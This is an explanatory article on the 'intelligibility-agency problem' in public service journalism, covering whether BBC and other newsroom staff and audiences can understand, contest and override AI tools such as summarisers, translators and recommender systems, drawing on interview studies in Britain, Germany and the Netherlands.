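# The intelligibility-agency problem: whether newsroom staff and audiences can understand and contest AI in public service journalism

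## What the intelligibility-agency problem is

The intelligibility-agency problem is the loss of agency that follows when people cannot understand the artificial intelligence (AI) that affects them. The term comes from research on public broadcasters, which now use AI to transcribe, translate, draft, rank and recommend news. A reporter who does not know that software chose the quotations on her screen will not ask what it left out. Similarly, a broadcaster that cannot inspect the model it rents has little basis for objecting when the supplier changes it. Bronwyn Jones, Rhianne Jones and Ewa Luger named the problem in a chapter of *Challenges and Developments in Public Service Journalism* (D'Arma, Michalis and colleagues, 2025).

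A public broadcaster is an organisation with a public remit, and usually public funding, that makes news for broadcast and online. Examples include the BBC in the United Kingdom, ARD and ZDF in Germany, and Swedish Radio. Academic writing groups these organisations as public service media, or PSM. Klaus Unterberger of ORF, the Austrian public broadcaster, writes in the preface to the same collection that public money shields them from commercial interests and direct political influence. They also face stricter checks than commercial media.

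AI can make it harder for a public broadcaster to meet the duties that come with this status. Impartiality requires it to treat the sides of a dispute fairly, so using a summarising tool that regularly cuts one side's caveats breaches that duty, however readable the summaries are. Universality means serving everyone, including speakers of small languages, but *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism*, a research summary from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), reports significant gaps in the tools for languages with few resources. Public accountability means giving viewers who complain a reasoned answer, which requires more than saying that the system produced the output. Jones, Jones and Luger consider news arguably the riskiest area for a public broadcaster to use AI.

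### What AI does in public broadcasters' news work

In *Public service media, responsible AI and user needs* (2025), Colette Brin, a journalism scholar at Université Laval, sorts newsroom uses of AI by stage of work. In newsgathering, AI monitors sources, sends alerts and analyses data. In production, it transcribes audio, translates, and proposes headlines and summaries. Journalists also use it to authenticate images and to spot claims worth checking in live debates. In distribution, AI personalises what each user sees, picks items to highlight and sends notifications.

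Single tools often cover several of these jobs. The French-language Swiss broadcaster RTS has run an application called BakerStreet since 2023, which staff can use to transcribe, translate, summarise or question text, audio and video. Staff draw on a shared library of prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. A journalist wrote and validated one prompt that summarises RTS news articles. Brin describes PEACH, a distribution tool from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of public broadcasters. PEACH is a recommender system, meaning software that chooses or orders the items each user is shown, and broadcasters in Ireland, Sweden, Germany, Lithuania and Portugal use it.

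*As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) describes how the BBC uses AI. At a Glance turns long articles into bullet points, and Style Assist rewrites local stories in the BBC's house style, a job that can take a person about 30 minutes. AI translation helps the BBC reach audiences in Poland, Hungary and Romania. A journalist reviews and approves every AI-assisted story before publication.

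AI is now common in public service newsrooms. INN, an American association of nonprofit newsrooms, surveyed 22 US public media outlets, and 20 of them reported using AI, most often to transcribe or summarise interviews. European broadcasters are moving AI tools into shared infrastructure. Czech Radio's *ORF, ARD, Švýcaři a EBU se spojily na vývoji AI* (2026) reported in September that ORF, ARD's cloud unit, the EBU and Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of a German retail group, were building a common operating environment for AiDitor, an AI-supported production system. EBU's *AI Forum 2026* (2026) reports that Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director general, told 200 senior decision-makers in March that public broadcasters had moved within a few years from early exploration to structured adoption and clearer governance.

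These uses vary widely in how much of the output anyone looks at. A journalist who doubts a transcript can replay the recording. A recommender system makes a different list for each user, and no editor reads them all. AI assistants, which are general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, paraphrase broadcasters' journalism when they answer the public's questions about the news, and the broadcasters do not run them.

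### The argument from intelligibility to agency

Jones, Jones and Luger start from the everyday sense of "intelligible", which is "capable of being understood". Even in this sense, intelligibility is relative to a person, since a lawyer may understand a contract that the tenant who signs it does not. The three authors then define intelligibility more strictly as "comprehension that enables intentional action", which means understanding a system well enough to do something about it. How much understanding that takes depends on the person and the task. An engineer repairing a translation model needs to know things about it that an editor deciding whether to publish its output does not.

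In the chapter, agency is the capacity to make practical and normative judgements among possible actions. A journalist makes a practical judgement when deciding whether a transcription tool will save time on a two-hour interview, and a normative one when deciding whether to upload a confidential source's voice to an outside company. Agency must also include the means to act on a judgement, which is otherwise of little use. Groups can have agency too. A newsroom exercises it by arguing and deciding together, and a broadcaster does so when its legal, technical, policy and editorial staff pool what they know and agree on what they want.

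The claim linking intelligibility and agency is that people cannot make real choices about a system without understanding it well enough, whatever choices they formally have. According to Jones, Jones and Luger, journalists and their organisations need that understanding to design or buy AI systems that fit journalistic principles, and to use them well in daily work. They also need it to report critically on AI, because the public depends on journalists to investigate the algorithms that governments and companies use. A reporter who cannot recognise AI in her own newsroom's software may well miss it in software used by a welfare office.

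AI is hard to understand for three reasons. The first is vocabulary. "AI" covers many techniques, researchers disagree about its boundaries, and advertising exaggerates it. Journalists therefore picture AI as a mixture of film robots, voice assistants and search engines, and may talk past the engineers they work with. The second reason is invisibility. AI sits inside other products, behind interfaces whose designers put ease of use ahead of explanation, so a journalist may use it all day without being able to point to it. This also makes it difficult for the organisation to list where its AI is. The third reason, known as black-boxing, is that people can observe what goes into a system and what comes out, but cannot fully know how the system gets from one to the other.

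Jones, Jones and Luger derive two imbalances of power from these causes. One is between journalists and the AI in their work. A journalist who cannot see why a system produced one result rather than another is poorly placed to challenge that result, but may still have to answer for it. Brin, drawing on earlier work by the same authors, notes that poor explanations and low AI literacy can lead newsrooms either to rely on the tools uncritically or to refuse them altogether.

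The other imbalance is between broadcasters and technology companies. Even the BBC cannot afford to develop many of its own models, so it buys or licenses models from other companies, or uses free versions. These companies restrict the information needed to audit their models and can change the product or its price at will. Kate Wright of the University of Edinburgh led interviews with 13 public media organisations in 2024 and 2025. More than half of the AI tools that public broadcasters use come from the United States, according to *Public service media put security first when choosing AI tools*. Each imbalance worsens the other. A broadcaster cannot tell its journalists what the supplier has not told it, and journalists who cannot recognise that the AI caused a fault will not report it to the people who negotiate with the supplier.

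The problem affects more than working conditions. Thäsler-Kordonouri and Koliska (2025), in *Journalistic Agency and Power in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that when journalists share editorial authority with opaque systems, power over the production of public knowledge can shift, which may weaken journalism as an independent watchdog. Jones, Jones and Luger warn that once AI has become part of a newsroom's infrastructure, there is less chance to question, reshape or reverse it. EBU (2025) quotes a foreword in which Eric Scherer, who chairs the EBU's News Committee, calls "the loss of human control" the elephant in the room.

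The chapter is mainly conceptual. It draws on three years of research at the BBC, from 2020 to 2023, including the interviews in *AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'* (Jones, Jones and Luger, 2022), but presents general insights and does not cite the data directly. It is written from the newsroom's side. Two of the three authors disclose that they worked for the BBC at the time of writing, one on responsible innovation in its research department and the other as a part-time journalist. Their position gave them access that outsiders seldom get, but it may also have inclined them to treat more agency for the broadcaster as good for everybody.

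Audiences, a third party to the same problem, also receive the output of systems they cannot inspect. They usually have less information for judging it than journalists do, since a listener has no recording to play back and no colleague in the technology department to ask. Their interests can also differ from the newsroom's. A broadcaster may fully understand its recommender system and still give users no way of knowing why it recommends particular items.

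### Three kinds of black box

The phrase "black box" covers different kinds of opacity, and a remedy for one kind doesn't fix another. Sometimes a system is opaque because a company keeps it secret, refusing to let outsiders inspect its model, algorithms or data. In that case somebody does know how the system works, and a contract or a law could oblige the company to disclose it.

Technical complexity is a different obstacle. The engineers who build a deep neural network, the kind of system behind most current language models, know its training data and its weights (the numbers it has learned), but they do not know precisely how it arrived at a given output. A newsroom cannot get that explanation through a contract, because the supplier does not have it.

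As of December 2026, researchers still cannot fully explain what happens inside a large language model. Even the model's maker, with full access to it, cannot do so, so a newsroom should not wait for a complete explanation. It can still test the system and learn where it tends to fail.

The third kind of black box comes from a lack of expertise. The information may be freely available, but in a form that the person who needs it cannot use. Training helps, and newsrooms still need much more of it. *The use of artificial intelligence in journalism* (2026), from the NCTJ, the British body that accredits journalism courses, records widespread reports of shortages of AI literacy. A commercial language model in a newsroom is often a black box in all three senses, so trained staff may still know nothing about the supplier's training data.

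### A summary that drops a qualification

An invented example helps distinguish the remaining terms. A health reporter writes that a new drug reduced hospital admissions among patients over 70 who had already had a heart attack. A summarising tool turns her article into three bullet points, the first of which is "New drug cuts hospital admissions". This leaves out which patients the finding applies to, but the sentence looks normal, and a hurried sub-editor might well let it through.

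Transparency means disclosing information about a system so that others can monitor, check or criticise it. Here, that could be a note to readers that AI wrote the bullet points, or an internal log of the model and prompt used. Either would show that a machine made the summary, but not why the summary left out the heart patients.

The newsroom needs explainability, which means conveying how a system reached an output in a form that a particular recipient can follow. For example, a sub-editor could follow an explanation that the prompt limits each bullet point to eight words and that the model tends to keep the main clause and cut the rest. A printout of the model's weights would contain far more information but wouldn't help her understand the output.

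Suppose she now knows that this tool often leaves out the conditions attached to medical findings. She always checks those conditions first, and she refuses to run the tool on stories about drug trials. This is intelligibility, meaning that she understands the tool well enough to act on what she knows. She may have gained this understanding by comparing fifty summaries with the original articles, without any explanation from the supplier.

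Contesting an output means questioning it and having the objection heard by someone who can change it. The reporter contests the summary when she takes it to the editor responsible for the prompt, who then has to consider rewriting it. If she sends her complaint to a mailbox that nobody reads, she hasn't contested the summary. A patient who reads the bullet point and writes to the broadcaster is also trying to contest it, but with much less direct access to anyone who can change it.

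Overriding is the most direct of these powers. The sub-editor restores the missing words or deletes the bullet point, before or after publication. She can do this without knowing anything about the tool, as long as she notices the error. Conversely, a journalist may understand a system's weaknesses very well but be unable to override it, because the software publishes automatically or because a manager has made its use compulsory. Intelligibility on its own does not produce agency, so the remedies that Jones, Jones and Luger propose include better governance and a role for journalists in design, as well as training.

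### Whether users need to understand their tools

One objection to requiring that AI be intelligible is that people rely all the time on things they do not understand. Few drivers could explain how a gearbox works, and journalists have for decades used cameras, telephone networks and search engines that most of them do not understand, without much harm to the news. On this view, the requirement singles out AI for no good reason.

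The objection is right that nobody needs to trace a signal through a neural network to use a transcript responsibly, and the chapter's definition requires only enough understanding to act. But ignorance of how a camera works is harmless because its failures are easy to see, as when a picture comes out black. A summary that has lost a qualification is harder to notice because it reads as smoothly as a correct one.

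Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi compare financial alerts with political and investigative journalism. Reuters, the commercial news agency, uses AI to publish some financial alerts within six to eight seconds. Traders quickly notice and react to a wrong figure, which alerts the newsroom to the error. In political or investigative journalism, an error may stay hidden for months or years. Errors in much of what public broadcasters publish are similarly slow to surface.

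People are also poor at noticing errors in fluent text. Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* describes a 2026 working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, who ran three studies with 1,372 participants. Participants adopted the AI's output even when it was deliberately wrong, and their confidence rose regardless. The studies did not observe sub-editors at work, and professional checking habits may offer some protection, but the result counts against assuming that people will catch an AI's errors simply by reading its output.

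The main reply to the objection is that an editor has editorial responsibility, whereas a driver does not have to justify the gearbox to anyone. The editor is professionally and legally answerable for what her organisation publishes, and she cannot pass that responsibility on to a supplier whose model misread an article. To answer for the model's output, she must be able to give reasons for having trusted it.

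A journalist can largely meet this duty for a single summary by checking it against the article, without examining the system that produced it. The BBC's rule that a journalist approves every AI-assisted story relies on this kind of check. But checking takes time, and checking outputs one by one misses faults that only appear across many of them. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told the Reuters Institute that one translated text cannot show whether a system uses male pronouns more than female ones, while 10,000 texts can. Similarly, each list a ranking system produces may look reasonable even if the lists together neglect a region or a subject.

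If editors remain responsible after losing the understanding and power they need to check an AI system's work, the human check becomes a way of assigning blame. Reuters Institute's *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?* borrows Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which news workers are blamed for errors beyond their control. It is therefore fair to hold an editor responsible for what is published only if she has been given that understanding and power. The understanding needed depends on the task. A spell-checker requires very little, while a system that decides which stories a million people see requires a great deal, though probably more from the broadcaster as an institution than from any one journalist.

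### Four questions to ask of a case

Who has agency in a particular newsroom or product, or under a particular law, is a factual matter, and four questions help to establish it. The answers can differ from person to person, as in the case of the drug-trial summary.

1. **Who can know that AI was in use?** The sub-editor can, because she opened the tool. A reader can only if there is a disclosure label, a notice telling the audience that AI made, altered or selected an item.
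2. **Who can find out why it produced what it did?** The editor who owns the prompt can discover the eight-word limit. The supplier may know more about the model's habits, and nobody can trace the whole route from article to bullet point.
3. **Who can object, and to whom?** The reporter can go to that editor. The reader needs a complaints channel that leads to a person with authority over the summary.
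4. **Who can change it or stop it?** The sub-editor can correct one bullet point, the prompt's owner can alter all future ones, and a senior manager can withdraw the tool. Only the supplier can change the model, and it can do so without asking any of them.

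## What journalists understand about the AI in their newsrooms

In the early 2020s, many BBC journalists suspected that AI was all around them at work but could not point to a tool that contained it. The title of the 2022 article *AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'* describes this contradiction. The article, by three researchers who later named the intelligibility-agency problem, compared how the BBC used AI in news production with how its journalists thought it did.

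### Fourteen interviews before ChatGPT

Jones and colleagues analysed documents to establish where BBC news used AI, interviewed fourteen journalists about how they made sense of AI and algorithms, and observed journalists at work. The interviews were semi-structured, so the researchers had a list of topics but could pursue others that came up. The documents were important because a journalist who does not know that her software contains AI cannot tell an interviewer about it.

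AI had become increasingly widespread in BBC news production. The interviews were part of a project that ran from September 2019 to May 2022 with the BBC as a partner. Luger and Jones report in the summary of *Intelligible Cloud & Edge AI (ICE-AI) Catalyser Project* that most uses of AI in news production relied on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from past data, or natural language processing, which handles speech and text.

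PETRAS's *AI & Journalism* (2022), a briefing from the same project, includes some less obvious uses of AI across the news industry. AI tagged articles by subject, turned text into audio, moderated readers' comments and predicted what audiences would click on, and those predictions influenced what newsrooms chose to cover. BBC researchers were also planning to use AI to edit the same news differently for different viewers.

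Few of these uses look like AI to the person using them. A subject tag, for example, just appears in a box on the screen. The interviewees relied on guesswork and imagination to picture what AI was, which can mislead. A journalist who expects AI to resemble a robot will not look for it in the tagging box, and one who thinks everything is AI has no way to decide which results to check.

Knowledge was also uneven. A later chapter by the same researchers, in the collection edited by D'Arma and colleagues, describes a few journalists who had computational training or worked alongside engineers, for example in BBC News Labs, an innovation team founded in 2012. Most editorial staff did little to develop or introduce technology and seldom joined discussions about it. Some lacked confidence and felt shut out, but they wanted to know more.

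The BBC was not unusual. *Towards a Normative Perspective on Journalistic AI* (Helberger, van Drunen and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews by de Haan and colleagues in Dutch newsrooms, where journalists were often unaware that they were using algorithmic tools. Those who noticed AI's influence tended to see it as a force that acted largely on its own, which gave them little reason to think they could direct it.

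Jones and colleagues warned that guesswork about AI could limit journalists' ability to use it effectively and responsibly. It could also keep them from questioning a tool's output, or whether the tool should be used at all. Adapting a tool is harder still, because a journalist must be able to tell an engineer what is wrong with it. Guesswork could also weaken reporting on AI, which affects the audience, for instance when a journalist repeats a company's claims about its product.

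In the later chapter, BBC technologists said that getting journalists to use new tools was a central difficulty, even after the BBC had spent heavily on building them. Poor understanding can therefore lead to too little use of AI as well as careless use.

These consequences are mostly reasoned predictions. The interviews show how fourteen people thought about AI, but they contain no evidence that a misunderstanding led to a published error. Fourteen interviews are also too few to establish what share of the BBC's thousands of journalists were guessing. The mismatch between the documents and the interviews is stronger evidence because it does not depend on journalists' own estimates of how much they knew.

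The study appeared on 26 November 2022, four days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its interviewees had not yet worked with generative AI, meaning systems that write text or make images on request. The AI they used was mostly hidden inside other software.

### What journalists know now

Chatbots removed one source of confusion, since a reporter who types a request into ChatGPT knows she is using AI. But the BBC researchers, who continued their work until 2023, found that journalists struggled to understand what AI could do, particularly after ChatGPT's release, when the weaknesses of language models were not yet widely known. AI also remains hidden in other products, and the BBC's *Guidance* on AI warns staff that tools from outside suppliers may contain it.

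The most detailed recent evidence comes from German local newspapers, which are not public broadcasters and usually have far smaller technical departments than the BBC. For *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, Cifliku and Heuer (2026) interviewed 21 journalists between June and August 2025. The journalists had worked in the profession for 19 years on average. Cifliku and Heuer found them through bylines in local and regional newspapers within 100 kilometres of their institute in western Germany, choosing people who covered subjects such as politics, health and education.

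In each interview, the journalist had to plan an investigation of local crime using hundreds of police press releases published online, first without AI and then with it. The researchers then showed videos of two prototypes that could do the collecting and counting. The user trains one by carrying out a task once in a web browser, and the software then repeats the task. The other takes written instructions and selects which pages to open on its own.

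Unlike the BBC interviewees, these journalists could readily say where they used AI. They used it to summarise, brainstorm, polish their writing and write headlines. One said that colleagues had praised his headlines, apparently unaware that they came from ChatGPT.

The journalists could also list AI's faults. Ten of the 21 mentioned errors or invented facts, and others said that AI missed a story's local context or that they could not control how it reached its results. These counts show only who raised a point in the interviews, so they are not estimates for German journalists in general. Still, the answers show much more awareness of AI than we would expect from people who could not name a single example.

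Their grasp of what AI could do was weaker. Few had used it to collect or analyse data. Six said they would avoid a task like the crime investigation because they lacked the training or skills, and one did not know how to begin. Three judged AI's limits by their experience with Google, reasoning that if it could not find a set of figures, automation probably could not either. However, the prototypes in the videos opened police reports one by one to build a table that nobody had published.

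The study's title comes from a participant who thought his colleagues expected too much of AI. Cifliku and Heuer conclude that local journalists have limited awareness of its full capabilities, so journalists seem to both overestimate and underestimate it. Cifliku and Heuer sought journalists without technical expertise and asked mostly about work with data. A study of investigative reporters, or of how people edit AI summaries, might have found more competence.

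Future journalists may be no better prepared than those already in newsrooms. *I know but I Imagine… Algorithmic Stories on the Borderline of Journalism* describes interviews with 41 journalism students at a private Polish university in May and June 2024. Most said they knew little about AI in the Polish media but still gave examples. One student thought AI was used literally everywhere, much as the BBC journalists had. The students had learned little about AI from scientific sources.

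Some of that ignorance was not the students' fault, since they were describing other people's newsrooms, and one pointed out that the media seldom tell audiences when they use AI. But the habit of filling gaps with plausible stories clearly continued after ChatGPT arrived. The NCTJ's 2026 report of widespread shortages of AI literacy among working journalists suggests that training has not caught up either.

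Journalists now recognise the AI tools they open themselves, and many know that these tools make mistakes, so the gap has narrowed in that respect. They are less able to say what a tool can do or why it produced a particular result. The comparison is rough because German local reporters in 2025 differ from BBC journalists in 2021 in many ways besides the date, and it doesn't show how well BBC staff understand their tools today.

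### Deferring to a tool known to be unreliable

One German participant warned about AI's errors and about relying on it too much. Yet in the same interview, he said he would not really need to see the steps an AI had taken, because he would trust it as he trusted his laptop.

Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) try to explain this kind of deference in *FAccT-Checked*, a narrative review that draws on 209 publications from several fields without following the fixed procedure of a systematic review. They argue that editorial authority can pass from journalists to language models without anybody deciding to transfer it. The journalist remains answerable for the article but has less control over how it was produced.

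Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output because computation seems more objective than human judgement. Even a sub-editor who knows that a summarising tool makes mistakes may assume, with twelve articles waiting, that this particular summary is fine. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that deadlines and mental overload encourage such shortcuts, and that confident, fluent text makes them more tempting.

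This part of the argument has the strongest experimental support. Shaw and Nave's finding that people adopt even deliberately wrong AI output fits it well, and the review cites research in which explanations increased people's reliance on a system whether or not its recommendation was correct. An explanation can apparently reassure a user without helping her spot a mistake. Most of these findings are about computer users in general.

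A second mechanism is specific to journalism. Language models can reproduce the vocabulary of news, its usual order of information and even one organisation's house style. In most newsrooms, text in house style has been written or edited by someone who knows the rules, so journalists reasonably treat the style as a sign of editing. When a model produces text in that style, journalists may assume that it also meets their organisation's standards of fairness and accuracy, even though it may not have been edited.

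The BBC's style tool shows how this could arise in ordinary work. According to the BBC's *Accuracy, trust, and style* (2025), journalists refine and polish the tool's redraft. A clumsy sentence in a story from outside the BBC might once have made an editor stop and ask what the writer meant, but the redraft may remove the clumsiness and leave any mistake behind it. This risk follows from the review's argument, and the BBC's account gives no sign that its journalists have become less careful.

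The same tool illustrates the third mechanism, AI's place in the workflow. By October 2025 the BBC was building it into the system journalists use to produce the news. An AI draft that appears there becomes the starting point, and the journalist then works by correcting it. Sorrentino and colleagues report that rejecting or heavily revising AI text often takes more mental effort than writing from scratch. They also cite research in which experts given ready-made suggestions came up with fewer new insights of their own.

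This can happen even if every correction is sound. Suppose an AI draft of a story on a hospital closure leads with the money saved. An editor may check each figure and fix the grammar but keep the draft's angle, without asking whether the story should have started with the patients who now have to travel further.

Unclear responsibility makes it easier to let such choices pass. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a "moral buffer", a feeling of distance from text one approved but did not write. A journalist can cite the tool's reasonable-sounding explanation as proof that she took care, and her managers can point out that a human approved the article. If the angle was unfair, each can blame someone or something else, and the model's developer never saw the story.

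How much of this happens in newsrooms is uncertain. The review cites studies of journalists who adapted their work to suit an algorithm they knew was unreliable, which is direct evidence of deference in the profession. But the larger claim, that these mechanisms together shift editorial authority to language models, is the reviewers' own inference. They selected publications that dealt with shifts in authority, so their collection cannot show how often newsrooms adopt AI without one. They acknowledge that another team might have organised the same literature differently.

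The German interviews also contain evidence against automation bias. Participants generally said that they did not trust AI's answers, and some checked them so thoroughly that they doubted whether AI saved them any time. Cifliku and Heuer concluded that AI had not interfered with the journalists' agency or creative process. However, they asked journalists about their habits and did not watch them edit. Journalists who describe themselves as sceptical in an interview may be less so at the end of a shift, and they might not notice any automation bias in themselves.

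### A shortage of knowledge, or of time and authority

If journalists defer to tools they already distrust, more training in how AI works may not help much. They may instead need more time to check its output and the authority to reject it. If so, framing the issue as an intelligibility-agency problem puts too much weight on understanding and too little on working conditions.

Helberger and colleagues write that exercising agency requires a real choice, the autonomy to act on one's convictions, and a sense of being able to shape the technology. They draw on research by Moran and Shaikh, who found that editors, managers and funders often make the initial decision to adopt AI. The journalists who have to use it may then come to see it as inevitable, and teaching them how language models work would not give them a say in that decision.

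Reluctance to use a tool does not always come from ignorance, since a reporter may understand it well and still decide that it isn't worth the trouble. One journalist interviewed by Cifliku and Heuer saw no point in adding new tools to an already overwhelming set of applications if they offered no extra value, and wanted the existing ones improved instead.

In the German study, eight participants described working with data as time-consuming, and two noted that nobody paid them for the extra effort. Five said that checking AI's output could use up the time AI was supposed to save, which one of them called an efficiency trap. Because these journalists knew that AI makes errors, they had to choose between checking everything and losing the time saved, or checking less and risking missed errors.

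But extra time is little help to journalists who do not know what to look for. The BBC interviewees could not have challenged a tagging system they did not know existed, however much time they had. The German reporter who had no idea how to begin the crime investigation needed instruction before a longer deadline could help him. Six of the 21 participants asked for more training and practice with AI. Of those who had received training from their newsrooms, two found it helpful and two thought it insufficient.

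Which shortage matters more seems to depend on the tool. When a journalist asks a chatbot to summarise her own article, she knows that she is using AI and has the original to check against. Lack of time is likely to be the main obstacle to finding an error, and lack of authority the main obstacle to refusing the tool. When AI is hidden in a supplier's software, journalists need knowledge first, because they won't object to a system they don't suspect exists. The interviews cannot measure the balance more exactly. That would require comparing how many errors were caught in newsrooms that added training and in newsrooms that added checking time.

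At the BBC the shortages reinforced each other. Staff could raise concerns about AI in working groups, forums and mailing lists, but few journalists and editors on the ground took part. Jones, Jones and Luger thought that many felt too uncertain and poorly informed to contribute. After workshops that gave them time to discuss the technology with colleagues, however, some changed their minds about whether they could influence it. Jones and colleagues had already argued in 2022 that the problem was social and cultural as well as technical, and that broadcasters should build understanding across the organisation and the profession as well as in individuals. Their position is therefore closer to the rival reading than the word "intelligibility" suggests.

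## How the BBC put its transparency principles into practice

The BBC committed to openness about its algorithms well before it tried generative AI on its news. In 2021 it published its Machine Learning Engine Principles, which tied the software behind its recommendations to public service values. In 2023 Hannes Cools asked the people who build and oversee that software what transparency and explainability meant in their work (*Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, 2025). Their answers varied with their jobs, and they disagreed about who was responsible for either.

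### Twenty-two interviews at the end of 2023

Cools, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, worked alongside the Responsible Innovation team in the BBC's research department while studying the "principles-to-practices gap", the difference between an organisation's general commitments and what its staff do. Between September and December 2023 he interviewed 22 staff for 45 to 75 minutes each, and held a workshop in London with six participants.

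He spoke to six designers, five data scientists, four people working on responsible AI, three editorial leads, two data managers and two legal staff. None was a reporter, so the study covers the colleagues who would have to explain AI to the journalists interviewed for the 2022 article. One contact at the BBC helped select the first interviewees, who then suggested others. This probably favoured people already interested in the subject.

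Most of the discussion was about recommender systems, especially those in iPlayer, the BBC's video streaming service. Recommendation was the BBC's most mature use of AI and involved many departments. The study did not cover generative AI because the BBC had told staff not to use tools such as ChatGPT for work.

The BBC's recommender systems rely mainly on collaborative filtering. If many people who watched one programme also watched another, the software recommends the second to the next person who watches the first. It needs no information about what either programme contains.

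### A grid of four kinds of transparency

Cools separates internal transparency, which is for staff, from external transparency, which is for the public, regulators and other outsiders. Each kind can concern the production of an algorithm (its aims, data, code and settings) or its producers (the people and organisations behind it). This gives four categories, and the BBC had practices in each.

| | For BBC staff | For audiences and other outsiders |
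|---|---|---|
| **Production** | Data teams kept "decision logs" for a function that pins items in the BBC Sounds audio app | Designers worked on notices headed "Why you're seeing this", which link to a short explanation of how the system selected a programme |
| **Producers** | Designers told colleagues which teams and individuals had worked on an interface | Staff discussed how notices in iPlayer should reflect the human supervision of recommendations |

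The decision logs were written records that helped data scientists and editors stay in agreement about a system. An editor who joined the project later could presumably look up what the team had decided. Technical teams also regularly demonstrated their methods to editors. Both the logs and the demonstrations dealt with choices that people made about the system, so neither would explain why a viewer got a particular programme.

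People need information about producers to contest a result. Cools counts a channel for reporting problems and asking questions as part of producer transparency. A viewer who learns how software chose a programme, but not who runs the software, has nowhere to take an objection. The BBC's example for this cell is the weakest of the four because it consists of discussions about what a notice might contain.

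### What each group wanted to know

The editorial leads understood transparency as being able to check that recommendations met the BBC's standards of accuracy, impartiality and ethics. Data scientists wanted to understand their systems well enough to improve them, and had to show colleagues where the data came from. One described people from the legal and editorial departments "checking up on us".

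The designers thought mostly about viewers and had to write short, accessible notices that still told people something useful. Legal staff were concerned with data protection law and audited the documentation of the code and its input data. They also kept records of who had built each system and helped when a large technology company would not disclose how its tool worked.

According to the study, senior leaders connected transparency with reputation and legal liability, and sometimes discussed what the BBC should not share. This account seems to come from their colleagues, since the list of interviewees includes nobody from the leadership or strategy teams.

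These needs are all reasonable, but meeting one does not meet the others. A lawyer may be satisfied that the records for a recommender system are complete, while an editor reading the same records still cannot tell what the system will show after a programme about suicide. Cools argues that such differences caused friction and inconsistency across the BBC. He gives better evidence that priorities differed than that they caused friction, because he reports few disputes. He also cautions that the views were those of individuals and only hint at how departments differ.

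### Liposuction after eating disorders

At the workshop, an editorial lead said that a BBC system had recommended a light-hearted programme about liposuction after a serious documentary on eating disorders. The pairing risked breaching the BBC's editorial guidelines and could have distressed someone who was watching the documentary because she had an eating disorder.

There may have been nothing wrong with either programme. Collaborative filtering could easily have paired them, since people who watch one programme about bodies and health may well watch another. Cools does not report what caused the match or how the BBC discovered it.

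A viewer could see the problem most easily because she had both programmes in front of her. She could have learned from a notice that software had chosen the recommendation, and perhaps that other viewers had watched both programmes. That would have explained the recommendation without making it acceptable. To get it changed, she would have had to complain to someone who knew which team ran the recommender system.

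That team could have investigated the cause and changed the system, but its data might not have revealed a problem. If people had clicked on the liposuction programme, the recommendation would have looked like a success. An editor would have recognised the mistake immediately if she had seen it, but a demonstration can cover only a small sample of a system's recommendations.

The BBC could have prevented the pairing more reliably with a rule, such as one stopping light programmes about weight or cosmetic surgery from following documentaries on eating disorders. An editor would have had to list the sensitive subjects, a data scientist to turn the list into a filter, and someone to label the programmes accurately. No department could have done this alone, so the regular meetings between editors and data scientists had a practical purpose beyond keeping both groups informed.

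### What got in the way

Several interviewees thought the BBC worked harder at being open with its audiences than with its own staff. Households pay for the BBC through the licence fee, so it had an obvious reason to explain recommendations to them. Explaining AI to colleagues had to fit around all their other work. One editorial lead said that people were always in meetings, and that tools like Microsoft's Copilot were easy to use but their limits were harder to understand.

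Openness with the public depends on openness with staff, who can hardly explain a system they do not understand. Some interviewees doubted that viewers wanted explanations at all, and a data scientist said most viewers just wanted the programmes. Audience studies are a better guide to what viewers want than the impressions of BBC staff.

The BBC's public role also made it cautious. A new system needed approval from many departments, which interviewees called part of a "public broadcaster disadvantage". But a data manager thought the delay had some value, because needing so many approvals forced teams to explain their decisions.

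Interviewees also worried that complete disclosure would confuse viewers and colleagues with too much information. The lead data scientist wanted to share knowledge where people needed it without "weighing people down with knowledge they don't need".

One designer was therefore working on four levels of disclosure. Level 1 gives basic information and level 4 gives specialists access to raw data. Cools does not describe levels 2 and 3. Level 1 might be enough for a viewer, but an outside auditor would need level 4.

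A broadcaster could abuse this approach by deciding that very little information is proportionate. Some interviewees insisted that the BBC must always reveal when AI had made or recommended something, because audiences would otherwise start to question everything the BBC did. That requirement is compatible with proportionate transparency if the BBC always discloses the use of AI and varies only the amount of detail. The BBC would still have to decide how much to tell its own journalists, who may need far more information than a viewer but would learn little from raw data.

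The most damaging obstacle was confusion about who was responsible. One interviewee thought it might be Editorial Policy, the unit that sets the BBC's editorial standards. Four mentioned the Responsible AI group, and the legal department was another possibility. One designer, who compared the situation to repairing a bus while driving it, had no idea who was responsible.

A data scientist said that everyone who worked with AI shared the responsibility. A designer objected that no one would then be responsible, since each person could point to someone else. A member of the responsible AI staff kept meeting colleagues who had not considered explainability until they were building a prototype, when design changes are usually harder to make.

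This confusion makes it harder to contest a result. The editorial lead understood what was wrong with the liposuction recommendation, but that would be of limited use if staff did not know who had to fix such problems.

### Similar gaps in Dutch newsrooms

Other news organisations have these problems too. Dodds, Vandendaele and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Silos as a Barrier to Responsible AI Practices in Journalism*, interviewed 14 editors, managers and journalists at four Dutch news organisations to look for knowledge silos, meaning parts of an organisation whose knowledge does not reach the rest. Four interviewees worked at NOS, a public broadcaster, and the others worked for the newspapers de Telegraaf and de Volkskrant and the commercial broadcaster RTL.

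The interviews revealed silos between professions and between levels of the hierarchy. An editor at de Telegraaf could not easily explain the language-processing tools in use there and referred the question to an IT colleague, who "knows about numbers". An editor at RTL was unsure whether a tool he had in mind counted as AI and wanted the interviewer to decide. As at the BBC, people sometimes passed responsibility to others, in this case the technology or legal team.

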